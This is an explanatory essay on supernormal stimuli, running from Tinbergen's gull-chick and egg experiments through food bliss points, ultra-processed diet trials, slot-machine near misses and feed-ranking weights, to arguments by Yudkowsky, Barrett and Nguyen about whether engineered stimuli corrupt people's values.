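# Superstimuli, engagement optimisation and the reshaping of human preferences

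## Supernormal stimuli in animals, and the different ways a want can change

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, draws a stronger response than the natural object for which an animal evolved or learned that response. The term comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Ethologists in the mid-twentieth century found that some birds preferred large or boldly marked fake eggs to real ones, and that gull chicks begged harder from a painted stick than from a model of a parent's head. Other writers have since applied the idea to people, usually citing sweets, slot machines and social media feeds.

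Companies that run feeds practise engagement optimisation, which means choosing or making content to increase measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Critics say this changes what people want instead of giving them what they already wanted. The harshest critics think engineered stimuli corrupt people's values. Milder critics blame weak self-control and think the values stay intact. Sceptics doubt there is anything special to explain, since people have always picked up tastes from their surroundings.

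Evidence from gulls can't settle that argument, but it shows more clearly than most human cases that an animal can prefer an artificial object to the real thing without any change in what it wants.

### The rod and the beak

A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen used this behaviour to find out which features of the parent matter to the chick. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that an innate response depends only on a few "sign stimuli". For example, a robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed robin whose breast is brown.

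If a response depends on so few features, an experimenter can exaggerate them. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck did this in 1950 with a series of slightly different model heads. Models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal head did. The most effective object was a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, though it looked nothing like a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on the result. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison in a closely related species, using 31 incubator-hatched chicks that were about a day old on average and had never seen a parent. Ross-Smith showed each chick a rod, a flat card head in profile and a card head drawn as if from below, in random order. The chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times per 30 seconds, the profile 17.1 times and the view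 from below 16.2 times.

The effect is real, but its size varied considerably between tests. In a second test, with 22 chicks, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head (20.9 against 10.4). In a third, where most of the other models had several of the rod's features, the ordinary head drew nearly as many pecks as the rod (20.1 against 22.0), and chance could easily explain the difference.

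Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately. White stripes on an otherwise ordinary head raised the rate from 10.4 pecks to 17.1, and a red bill raised it to 13.9, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. The separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, and the complete rod received 10.5 more pecks than the ordinary head. Tinbergen had described this kind of addition in other animals under the name "heterogeneous summation". Thickening the rod increased pecking only up to a point. Among rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, chicks pecked most at those of 3 to 4.5 millimetres.

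Textbooks often pair the rod experiment with a simpler one, in which chicks supposedly preferred a red patch on the bill to patches of other colours. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in procedure, since he had presented the red model more often than the rest. He adjusted the figures but never ran the corrected experiment. ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the old models. Red again failed to come first when they presented it more often, but it did come first when they showed every model equally often, and the order of the others stayed the same. This supported Tinbergen's explanation, though the famous result had rested on his adjusted figures. In a companion paper, ten Cate discussed the changing account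 in terms of "expectancy biases", the pull of what a researcher expects to find (abstract posted on a blog by his former doctoral student Machteld, 2013).

None of this applies to the rod, which comes from a different experiment. But in the replication, the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately when they saw it too often, which is relevant to superstimuli generally. Ross-Smith likewise found that whichever model came third got fewer pecks than whichever came first.

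### Eggs too large to lay

Tinbergen and the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz studied how a greylag goose uses the underside of its bill to roll a stray egg back into the nest. The goose does the same with a golf ball or a doorknob and, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen*, even with an egg too large for any goose to have laid. Tinbergen reported that herring gulls would incubate rounded objects of widely varying size and colour. Red objects were the exception, because gulls throw them out of the nest. A gull that found a red wooden egg among its own kept starting to sit down and then pecking at it, because the egg's shape and colour set off different responses.

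Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied the question most thoroughly. He made about two hundred fake eggs and set them out in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds ignored flat and square eggs, would do anything to retrieve a big one with rounded corners, and cared little about colour or spots. In the full results, however, colour and speckling did matter, and the gulls clearly preferred a green, densely speckled dummy one and a half times the normal size to a real egg. They also showed a weaker attraction to the normal size, which Baerends's group attributed to fear of the largest dummies.

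### Why a preference overshoots

The usual evolutionary explanation starts from the range of objects an animal's ancestors met. Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection can act on one side of a preference but not the other. Suppose gulls that favour larger eggs raise more young, perhaps because the undersized objects near a nest are mostly pebbles and duds. Selection will then favour a response that increases with size. Because ancestral gulls never met eggs twice the normal size, preferring them never reduced the number of young, and the response keeps increasing beyond the natural range.

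Responses do seem to slope in this way within the natural range. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that ordinary variation in the size of the parent's spot strongly affects how hard chicks beg. Outside that range, the slope is an accident of how the nervous system works, and it doesn't show until the animal meets an extreme stimulus, which may come from an experimenter or from another species. Cuckoo chicks have large, colourful gapes and intense calls that, according to Ross-Smith, stimulate foster parents more than their own young do, though not every study agrees. The cuckoo is probably a closer parallel to a commercial product than the rod is, because its exaggerated signals benefit the cuckoo rather than the foster parents.

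Learning produces the same overshoot within a single lifetime, which psychologists call peak shift. In the classic demonstration, from 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres and withheld the reward when the key was lit at a different wavelength. Hanson then showed the birds a range of colours. If the unrewarded wavelength had been close to 550, they pecked most at a colour on the opposite side of 550, which had never been rewarded. This peak in pecking moved further the closer the unrewarded wavelength was to 550, and did not move when it was far away.

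A simple model shows why this happens. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each of an animal's receptor cells. The overlap of two stimuli a and b is the sum of the products, cell by cell:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Write s⁺ for the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ for the unrewarded one. The animal's tendency to respond to some new stimulus s then follows the difference between its two overlaps:

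d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

If a single receptor detects brightness, and the unrewarded light activates it to 0.2 and the rewarded light to 0.5, then d for any light is 0.3 times the activation it produces. The rewarded light scores 0.15, and a brighter light that the animal has never seen, with an activation of 0.8, scores 0.24. The score keeps rising until the receptor can't respond more strongly. Colour works differently, because changing the wavelength shifts activation from some cells to others and leaves the total about the same. A colour a little beyond s⁺ loses some overlap with s⁺ but more with s⁻, so d rises. A colour further out has little overlap with s⁻ left to lose but keeps losing overlap with s⁺, so d falls. The peak is therefore slightly past the rewarded colour, as in Hanson's pigeons.

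Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed the evidence from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. They also found that the big overshoots come where a stimulus grows more intense. Where it is only rearranged, as with colour, the best novel stimulus does not do much better than the familiar one. Caricature is the everyday human case. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* explains that a cartoonist in effect subtracts the average male face from Richard Nixon's and amplifies what remains, and viewers find the drawing more like Nixon than Nixon was. (Neuroscientists have gone further and synthesised images to drive particular neurons.)

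It is less certain what the gull's rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill as a chick in the nest sees it, from underneath, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this directly with a card head drawn from below, but it did no better than the one drawn in profile. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot also peck eagerly at rods. The rod may instead exaggerate features of food, since worms and small fish are often thin, reddish and ringed. Conover and Miller noticed in 1981 that ring-billed gull chicks peeped at realistic heads but pecked at rods in near silence, as if they took the rod for food rather than a parent. Ross-Smith found some support for this in the food that chicks chose, but could not rule out that the preference for rods is merely a by-product of the nervous system. If the food explanation is right, the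 rod appeals to a chick's want for food, which textbooks have for generations mistaken for a response to the parent.

### What the rod leaves alone

Whichever want it is, the chick had it before it saw the rod. Ross-Smith's incubator chicks had no experience of bills, rods or worms, and they preferred the rod within hours of hatching. The rod revealed an existing preference, meaning a disposition to rank one option above another, rather than creating one. Nobody has shown that chicks want their parent's bill any less after pecking at a rod.

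Birds' preferences can change. After Baerends's group let herring gulls incubate peculiar dummies, the gulls preferred to retrieve those dummies, unless a strong inborn preference conflicted. Hanson's pigeons had no special interest in light near 550 nanometres until training gave them one. These are preference shifts, meaning changes in what an animal wants that outlast the stimulus that caused them. An observer who saw only a gull pulling a strange egg into its nest could not tell whether the egg had triggered an old preference or the gull had acquired a new one.

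The same problem arises with people, and it is worse. Suppose someone opens a video app forty times a day. An economist might call this a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person does rather than what they say. But at least five different things could explain those forty visits, and they call for quite different responses.

The stimulus may trigger a want without changing it, as the rod does. For example, a man walks past a bakery, smells bread and buys a roll. He liked bread yesterday and will like it as much tomorrow, and if the bakery closes he will not miss it on his way home.

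Or it may weaken self-control. A woman who has decided to eat nothing before dinner sits down tired beside an open bag of crisps and finishes it. She still ranks waiting above eating the crisps and, unlike the man with the roll, is annoyed with herself.

People can act out of habit without even a momentary desire to do so. A driver who means to visit a friend on Saturday takes the exit for the office, because they drive there five days a week. Repetition has linked the action to a cue, and the cue now triggers it largely regardless of what the driver wants. Moving house or changing jobs is often enough to break the habit.

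Learning a new taste is a deeper change. Most people dislike their first coffee, but some keep drinking it for the company or the caffeine, and a year later they enjoy the bitterness and seek it out. The coffee itself has become pleasant to them, and they still look for a café after moving to a new city.

Finally, a person may change a belief or a value. Someone reads about how farms treat pigs and gives up bacon, while still finding the smell delicious. This may come partly from a corrected belief about the facts and partly from a new view of what matters. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, but only the second changes what the person ultimately wants.

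Two further distinctions help to sort real cases, which are usually mixtures. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two normally go together, but experiments can separate them. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will not seek out food, yet they still make the facial movements of enjoyment when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward but show no sign of enjoying it more. So a person may increasingly want to use an app that gives no more pleasure than before, or even less. That is a change in wanting, whereas the coffee drinker came to like something new.

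The other distinction is between first-order preferences, such as wanting to scroll, and second-order preferences, which are about which preferences to have, such as wishing one did not want to scroll. Philosophers disagree about how much authority second-order preferences carry. They matter here because a preference shift can be welcome, as it is for the coffee drinker who is glad of the new taste. To make their case, the strongest critics of engineered stimuli need to show value corruption, meaning a preference shift for the worse by a standard that the person held, or would hold on reflection. Forty visits a day would be weak evidence of that on their own. One would also want to know whether the user still feels drawn to the app after a few weeks without it, whether the visits still give any pleasure, and what the user would choose to want if asked away from the screen.

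## How foods, gambling machines and feeds are engineered

Tinbergen built his model heads by hand, showed them to chicks and counted the pecks. Food companies, slot-machine makers and social media platforms test their products on customers in a similar way, but with many more versions and far more responses.

### Sugar, fat and salt

The American food scientist Howard Moskowitz started with sugar water. In an interview with Retro Report, a documentary producer, he describes giving people about eight solutions of different strengths and asking how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. Sweetness turned out to be simple. Moskowitz (1971), in *The Sweetness and Pleasantness of Sugars*, worked with 43 sugars and found that for most of them the sweetness S grows with the concentration C according to

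S = kCⁿ

where k depends on how sweet the particular sugar is. A stronger solution therefore always tastes sweeter. Liking climbs as sugar increases, reaches a peak and then drops. The peak is the "bliss point".

A product developer can find the peak by fitting a curve to people's ratings. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that liking L on a 100-point scale depends on the grams of sugar s in 100 millilitres of a drink:

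L = 20 + 12s − 0.6s²

This curve peaks at 10 grams of sugar, with a score of 80. At 5 or 15 grams the score is 65. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a drink with 8 grams still scores 77.6. The maker could leave out a fifth of the sugar and people would like the drink almost as much.

Real products have many ingredients, and the best amount of one usually depends on the others, so Moskowitz varied several at once. Michael Moss, who wrote *Salt Sugar Fat*, reports that Moskowitz developed a new Dr Pepper flavour by testing 61 slightly different formulations in 3,904 tastings and analysing the results by regression. Moskowitz also found that people fall into groups with different bliss points, which is why Prego pasta sauce eventually came in 37 varieties. He denies that any of this makes food addictive and says it only makes food delicious.

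Fat may have no such peak. In *The battle over “food addiction”*, Lustig (2025) cites research in which people of normal weight liked high-fat food more when sugar was added, and their preference showed no upper limit as the fat increased. Lustig openly campaigns for recognition of food addiction. Foods rich in both fat and carbohydrate are rare in nature but common in shops, and researchers have tested whether the combination has an effect of its own.

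Hoch, Pischetsrieder and Hess (2014), in *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, offered 18 well-fed rats pairs of powdered foods for ten minutes at a time. Each powder contained ordinary chow plus either crushed potato chips or some component of them. When the rats chose between the chip mixture and the carbohydrate mixture, 99 per cent of what they ate was the chip mixture. Against the fat mixture, the figure was 83 per cent, and against a mixture with both fat and carbohydrate, it was only 54 per cent. Calories can't be the whole explanation, because the rats also strongly preferred fat-free chips to the carbohydrate mixture, which had more energy.

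The human evidence is weaker. In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues, 2021), 60 hungry American adults bid up to $5 for 120-calorie portions of snacks. The 30 participants of healthy weight bid more for snacks combining fat and carbohydrate than for mainly carbohydrate snacks, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people liked each food. They did not clearly bid more for the combined snacks than for mainly fatty ones, though participants in an earlier German study had. Among the 30 participants with overweight or obesity, the mix of nutrients made no significant difference to bids.

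Salt comes in with the usual definition of "hyper-palatable" food, which Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan published in *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (2019). They collected foods that earlier researchers had described in such terms, looked up the nutrients and found three clusters. A food counts as hyper-palatable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- **Fat and sodium:** more than 25 per cent of calories from fat, and at least 0.30 per cent sodium by weight.
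- **Fat and sugar:** more than 20 per cent of calories from fat, and more than 20 per cent from sugar.
- **Carbohydrate and sodium:** more than 40 per cent of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20 per cent sodium by weight.

The chips that Hoch and colleagues bought in a German supermarket were 35 per cent fat, 49 per cent carbohydrate and 1.8 per cent salt by weight. Fat has about nine calories a gram, and carbohydrate and protein have about four, so about 59 per cent of the calories came from fat. Salt is roughly two-fifths sodium, so the chips were about 0.7 per cent sodium by weight. They therefore pass the first test easily, but they narrowly fail the third because only about 37 per cent of their calories came from carbohydrate.

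About 62 per cent of the foods in a large US government database met the definition of hyper-palatable. The definition covers a lot of home cooking, since buttered, salted vegetables can qualify. Fazzino and colleagues based the thresholds on foods that researchers already suspected of being hyper-palatable, not on how much people eat.

### Two trials of ultra-processed food

The label "ultra-processed" comes from the NOVA classification, which sorts foods by how manufacturers make them and puts industrial formulations of refined ingredients and additives in its most processed group. Many ultra-processed foods are also hyper-palatable, but a food can be one without being the other.

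Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) ran the first randomised trial of an ultra-processed diet, reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital ward of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. Both diets offered about twice as much food as each person needed, with nearly the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium.

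People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, all from carbohydrate and fat. The difference narrowed slightly, to 459 calories a day, in the second week. People gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

The bliss point doesn't obviously explain this, because participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing. The diets were also less closely matched than they appear, because the ultra-processed meals came with drinks containing dissolved fibre supplements, which lowered the average calories per gram. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. They also had slightly less protein, but Hall and colleagues calculated that people eating more to make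 up for this could explain at most half of the difference in intake.

Participants in the trial spent one day each week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and on those days they ate set menus that were not served on other days. Intake on chamber days was almost identical on the two diets, a detail that has attracted little notice. Either the particular dishes matter a good deal or a day in a sealed chamber changes how people eat.

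Hall later began a trial to separate some of these causes by comparing a minimally processed diet with three ultra-processed ones that differ in calories per gram and in their share of hyper-palatable food. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results for 18 of the planned 36 participants, and summarised them in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action*. People ate about 1,000 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet that was high in both than on the minimally processed diet. They did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both, despite its many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. When the diet was high only in calories per gram, they still overate, though perhaps by less. Once again ratings of pleasantness did not differ significantly, and this time neither did eating speed.

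Hyper-palatable food supplied 53 per cent of the calories in the minimally processed meals, against 74 per cent in the highest diet, so the "low" diets were not especially low in it. Hall's interim results therefore suggest that calories per gram matter more than any special combination of ingredients. Eating speed may still have a separate effect. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets, each about 95 per cent ultra-processed, that differed in how fast people tend to eat the foods. The effect on intake lasted through both fortnights.

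The UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), studied the question in people's homes rather than on a ward. The researchers recruited 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity, most of them women, who got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. Each participant was assigned to follow an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, in random order, with a four-week break in between. The researchers delivered all the food, and participants could eat as much as they wanted. Both diets followed the UK government's guidance on healthy eating.

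People lost weight on both diets, losing 2.06 per cent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food, a difference of about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87). The order of the diets affected the result, and in the first eight weeks alone the difference was 1.86 points. Participants also reported that their control over cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet, although they rated its flavours lower.

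Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects to describing this as "excess consumption" when both groups lost weight. He adds that 18 per cent of participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none did on the other, even though the food was free. His broader complaint, that the published trials compare diets that differ in much more than processing, is correct. Hall's trial shows that a diet of common industrial foods can make people eat considerably more. It does not show which feature of the diet is responsible, and UPDATE suggests that a healthier selection of the same class of foods need not cause weight gain.

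### Slot machines

A slot machine pays out on a schedule the player can't predict. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner compared ways of rewarding pigeons for pecking. A bird that got food after every fiftieth peck tended to pause once it had eaten. On a variable-ratio schedule, where the number of pecks required varied around an average of fifty, the bird pecked fast and hardly paused, since the next peck might bring food.

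Modern slot machines use a random version of this, in which each spin has the same chance of winning whatever came before. If one spin in ten pays something, a player who has just lost nineteen times still has a one-in-ten chance on the next. Runs of twenty losses are not rare, because the chance that any given twenty spins all lose is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

Near misses depend on how the machine displays a loss. On an old mechanical reel with 22 stopping places, each came up equally often. In 1984, Inge Telnaes patented a system in which a computer draws a number from a larger range and a table assigns each number to a place on the reel. Suppose there are 64 numbers, and the designer gives one to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the blanks directly above and below it. The jackpot symbol then lands just off the payline ten times as often as on it, compared with twice as often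 on the mechanical reel. With three such reels, the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 262,144, though a player who sees 22 places on each reel might reasonably estimate 1 in 10,648.

Clark and colleagues, in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), found that people rated near misses as less pleasant than ordinary losses but were keener to continue after them, provided they had chosen the symbol themselves. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rodents. It is less clear whether near misses keep people playing longer. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2020), Pisklak, Yong and Spetch reviewed the research, ran new experiments with pigeons and people, and found little support for the idea.

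Video machines added another technique, the loss disguised as a win. A player can bet on many lines across the screen at once. Suppose she bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, for a total of $1.00, and one line wins a prize worth six times the line bet, or 30 cents. The machine flashes, plays its winning tune and counts up the 30 cents, even though she has lost 70 cents on the spin. If she had bet the whole dollar on that one line, the same prize would have paid $6.00, but most spins would have paid nothing and played no winning tune.

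In *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues measured how much novice players sweated during such spins. They sweated about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after plain losses. When Dixon's group later paired these spins with a losing sound instead of a winning one, players became much better at recognising them as losses.

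The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heaviest players told her they were not there to win. A woman Schüll calls Mollie said she wanted to keep playing, to stay in the "machine zone" where nothing else mattered. Players described losing track of time, money and their own bodies. A large win could be unwelcome because it broke the rhythm of play.

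According to Schüll, designers learned to supply this. They speak of "time on device", and they replaced coins and levers with banknote readers and buttons, which raised the pace from around 300 games an hour to 600 or more. Small, frequent payouts, including disguised losses, made the balance fall more gradually, which let sessions last longer. Faster play raises revenue. If a machine returns 90 per cent of what players stake, someone betting $1 a spin loses an average of $30 an hour at 300 spins and $60 at 600.

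Schüll's evidence comes largely from people who had serious gambling problems, so we can't use it to estimate how common the zone is among casual players. It does complicate the explanation based on unpredictable rewards. If Mollie is typical of heavy players, payouts matter to them mainly because they allow more spins.

### Ranked feeds

A platform with a ranked feed mostly selects from what its users have already posted. When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post would take too long. Twitter (now X) said in 2023 that it picked about 1,500 posts from the hundreds of millions published each day. About half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest from accounts that similar people had engaged with.

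A neural network then predicts, for every candidate, how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. Post A is a holiday photo that the user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on. Post B is an argument about parking, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment.

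Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25

Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65

The argument, post B, ranks first even though the user is half as likely to like it. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 1.67 likes, so a weight well below 15 would have the same result.

Some of the weights that platforms have used are public. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* published Facebook's, taken from internal documents, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). These weights date from a 2018 redesign meant to promote "meaningful social interactions". Twitter published its own in April 2023. The table scales both sets so that a like equals 1.

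| Predicted action | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | none |
| Share without added text | 5 | 2 |
| Reply or substantial comment | 30 | 27 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | not known | 150 |
| Watching half of a video | not known | 0.01 |
| "Show less often", block or mute | not known | −148 |
| Report | not known | −738 |

Facebook also adjusted its points for how close the two people were. Both companies gave comments a large weight, but that does not by itself give comments a large influence, because replies are much rarer than likes. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.4 per cent chance of replying, the two actions add nearly equal amounts to Twitter's score. Twitter's engineers said they originally set the weights to produce roughly this balance and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's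 overall metrics.

Companies do change the weights their feeds give to different reactions. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the platform did not fall.

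In January 2026 X published the code for a rebuilt system. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict about fifteen possible responses to each post, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, based on the user's recent actions. The transformer is based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, and replaces many signals that engineers used to define by hand. The system still combines the predictions in a weighted sum, but X did not publish the weights, so the public knows less about them than in 2023. Meta does not publish Facebook's current weights either. It says Facebook's system also gathers posts, predicts responses and combines the predictions into a score. Some of these predictions are about how users would answer a survey asking whether a post was worth their time. Meta also relies more on posts from accounts people don't follow,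 which by 2024 made up about 30 per cent of posts in the Facebook feed.

A platform runs a live A/B test to decide whether a new weight or model is an improvement. It randomly assigns some users to the new version, leaves others on the old one and compares what they do over days or weeks. Suppose each group has a million people, who spend an average of 30 minutes a day in the app with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 30 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.04 minutes. A gain of 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, a day is more than twice that, so the company can detect it. Fifty such gains, if they add up, would increase average daily use by five minutes.

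### What the makers measure

All three industries measure a response, vary the product and keep whatever raises the response. Tinbergen also measured responses and varied his rods, but he had no reason to keep making the most effective one. The makers don't need to know why a version works. A baker who keeps the best-selling recipe may end up with softer bread without having thought about chewing.

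The resulting product therefore depends heavily on which response its designers measure. Moskowitz asked people how much they liked a drink, so he could tell from their ratings when it was too sweet. Casinos record bets and playing time through loyalty cards, and platforms record clicks, replies and time spent. Those measures can rise while enjoyment stays flat. In Hall's first trial, weighing the leftovers would have shown a difference in intake of 500 calories a day between the two diets, even though a tasting panel would have rated them about equally pleasant.

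Feeds also differ from food and most slot machines in how quickly they adjust to one person. Everyone who buys a given variety of Dr Pepper gets the same formula, but a feed's next selection depends on what its user did a few minutes ago. The system learns from the user's responses while the user learns from the feed. The score described above counts only the predicted response to each post and has no term for what the user will want next month.

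## The view that engineered stimuli corrupt what people value

Some critics think that ignoring people's future wants damages their values, and that the damage will get worse as optimisation improves. The writers who developed this argument came from different fields and did not all defend the same claim.

### Competing to tempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) opens with the deaths of at least three people who had played online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, blames competition. If people are free to buy games, companies will sell the most engaging ones they can make. Suppose, for illustration, that a studio could take half of a competitor's customers by making its game 5 per cent more addictive. No studio could then stop at the current level without risking its customers. The incentive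 to make games more engaging continues even after they become more absorbing than anything people evolved with, and after players begin to suffer.

Yudkowsky considers whether lost revenue might restrain game studios. A player who loses his job can't pay his subscription, so a studio might aim for a game that is fun for most people and ruinous for only a few. He doubts a studio would keep to this aim for long if a rival were willing to go further.

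His other main example is the candy bar. Taste used to be a fair guide to nutrition, but a confectioner can now supply the taste without the nutrition. Customers can't taste healthfulness, so sellers have less reason to provide it. Yudkowsky overstates one detail when he writes that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, and animal fat is nearly pure. Equal parts of the two would contain more sugar and more fat than ice cream does, but few people crave that mixture, so the appeal that confectioners have found by trial and error must come from more than concentration.

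The essay is mostly about temptation. Yudkowsky attributes the gamer's failure to stop to limited willpower, which evolved to handle weaker temptations and which he thought people use up as they resist. (Large attempts to replicate this depletion have since found little or no effect.) Someone who has run out of willpower still has their values. Even the essay's bleakest example, from an online novel by Simon Funk, doesn't clearly involve a change in anyone's values. In the novel, humanity dies out because artificial children are cuter and more fun to raise than real ones, and so offer more of what parents have always wanted.

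Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, made the comparison with animals explicit in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argued that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah, and that people now manufacture supernormal stimuli for those instincts. Her examples include sweets, pornography, television, huge-eyed stuffed animals and "diatribes about menacing enemies", which she connects to the wars of the twentieth century. Researchers have tested few of these examples in anything like the way Tinbergen tested animals.

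Animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when an experimenter builds them, although nature has exploitative signals too, such as those of cuckoo chicks. People make their own. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) argues that a laboratory animal that escapes will go back to natural stimuli, but people can't easily escape from a world they have built themselves. An animal that goes back to natural stimuli still wants what it wanted before. If people are like that animal, their surroundings have trapped them but haven't changed what they want.

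Barrett recommends some regulation, but above all she wants people to recognise supernormal stimuli and use their "giant brain" to override them. That advice only works for someone who still values something better than the stimulus. Her book makes a stronger case that modern surroundings harm people than that they change what people value.

### When a score replaces a value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a person with rich, subtle or still-forming values who enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version, exactly as supplied, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen gives the example of a couple, John and Shelley, who on a long European holiday turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed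 that they had not met the day's goal.

People join Twitter to have fun and meet others, but some come to care more about likes and followers. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, Nguyen argues that the platform makes conversation something like a game by scoring it, and that the scores have little to do with people's varied reasons for talking.

His most detailed case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants read about each school's mission, visited campuses and talked to people. Some schools focused on academic research, some on corporate law and others on serving poor communities nearby. Choosing among them made applicants think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be.

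The ranking depended most on incoming students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that put its effort into a local community therefore tended to fall in the ranking, and it then quickly lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen doesn't count this as clear value capture, since administrators may have kept their values but had no choice. His real example is the students. Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and found that most applicants seemed to care about the rankings directly. These applicants assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school, which they took to be the one the magazine ranked highest.

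Online discussions can't fully settle what the applicants valued. Employers care about rankings too, so by "best" the applicants may have meant "most likely to get me a job". A better test would be whether an applicant still preferred the higher-ranked of two schools after learning that both led to the same jobs. Another of Nguyen's examples partly avoids this problem. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, along with a long report on how crude the ranking is. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, though no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the prestige of a high rank.

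Nguyen also describes a form of capture that surveys would miss. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding. But she judges whether a particular article succeeded by its citations, and then writes more like the highly cited ones. Her stated values haven't changed, but citations now determine what counts as meeting them. Nguyen calls this "application capture" and suspects that it is as common as the wholesale kind. It differs from deliberately using a score as a rough guide. Someone who counts steps for three months, and stops if she doesn't feel better, still controls how she uses the count.

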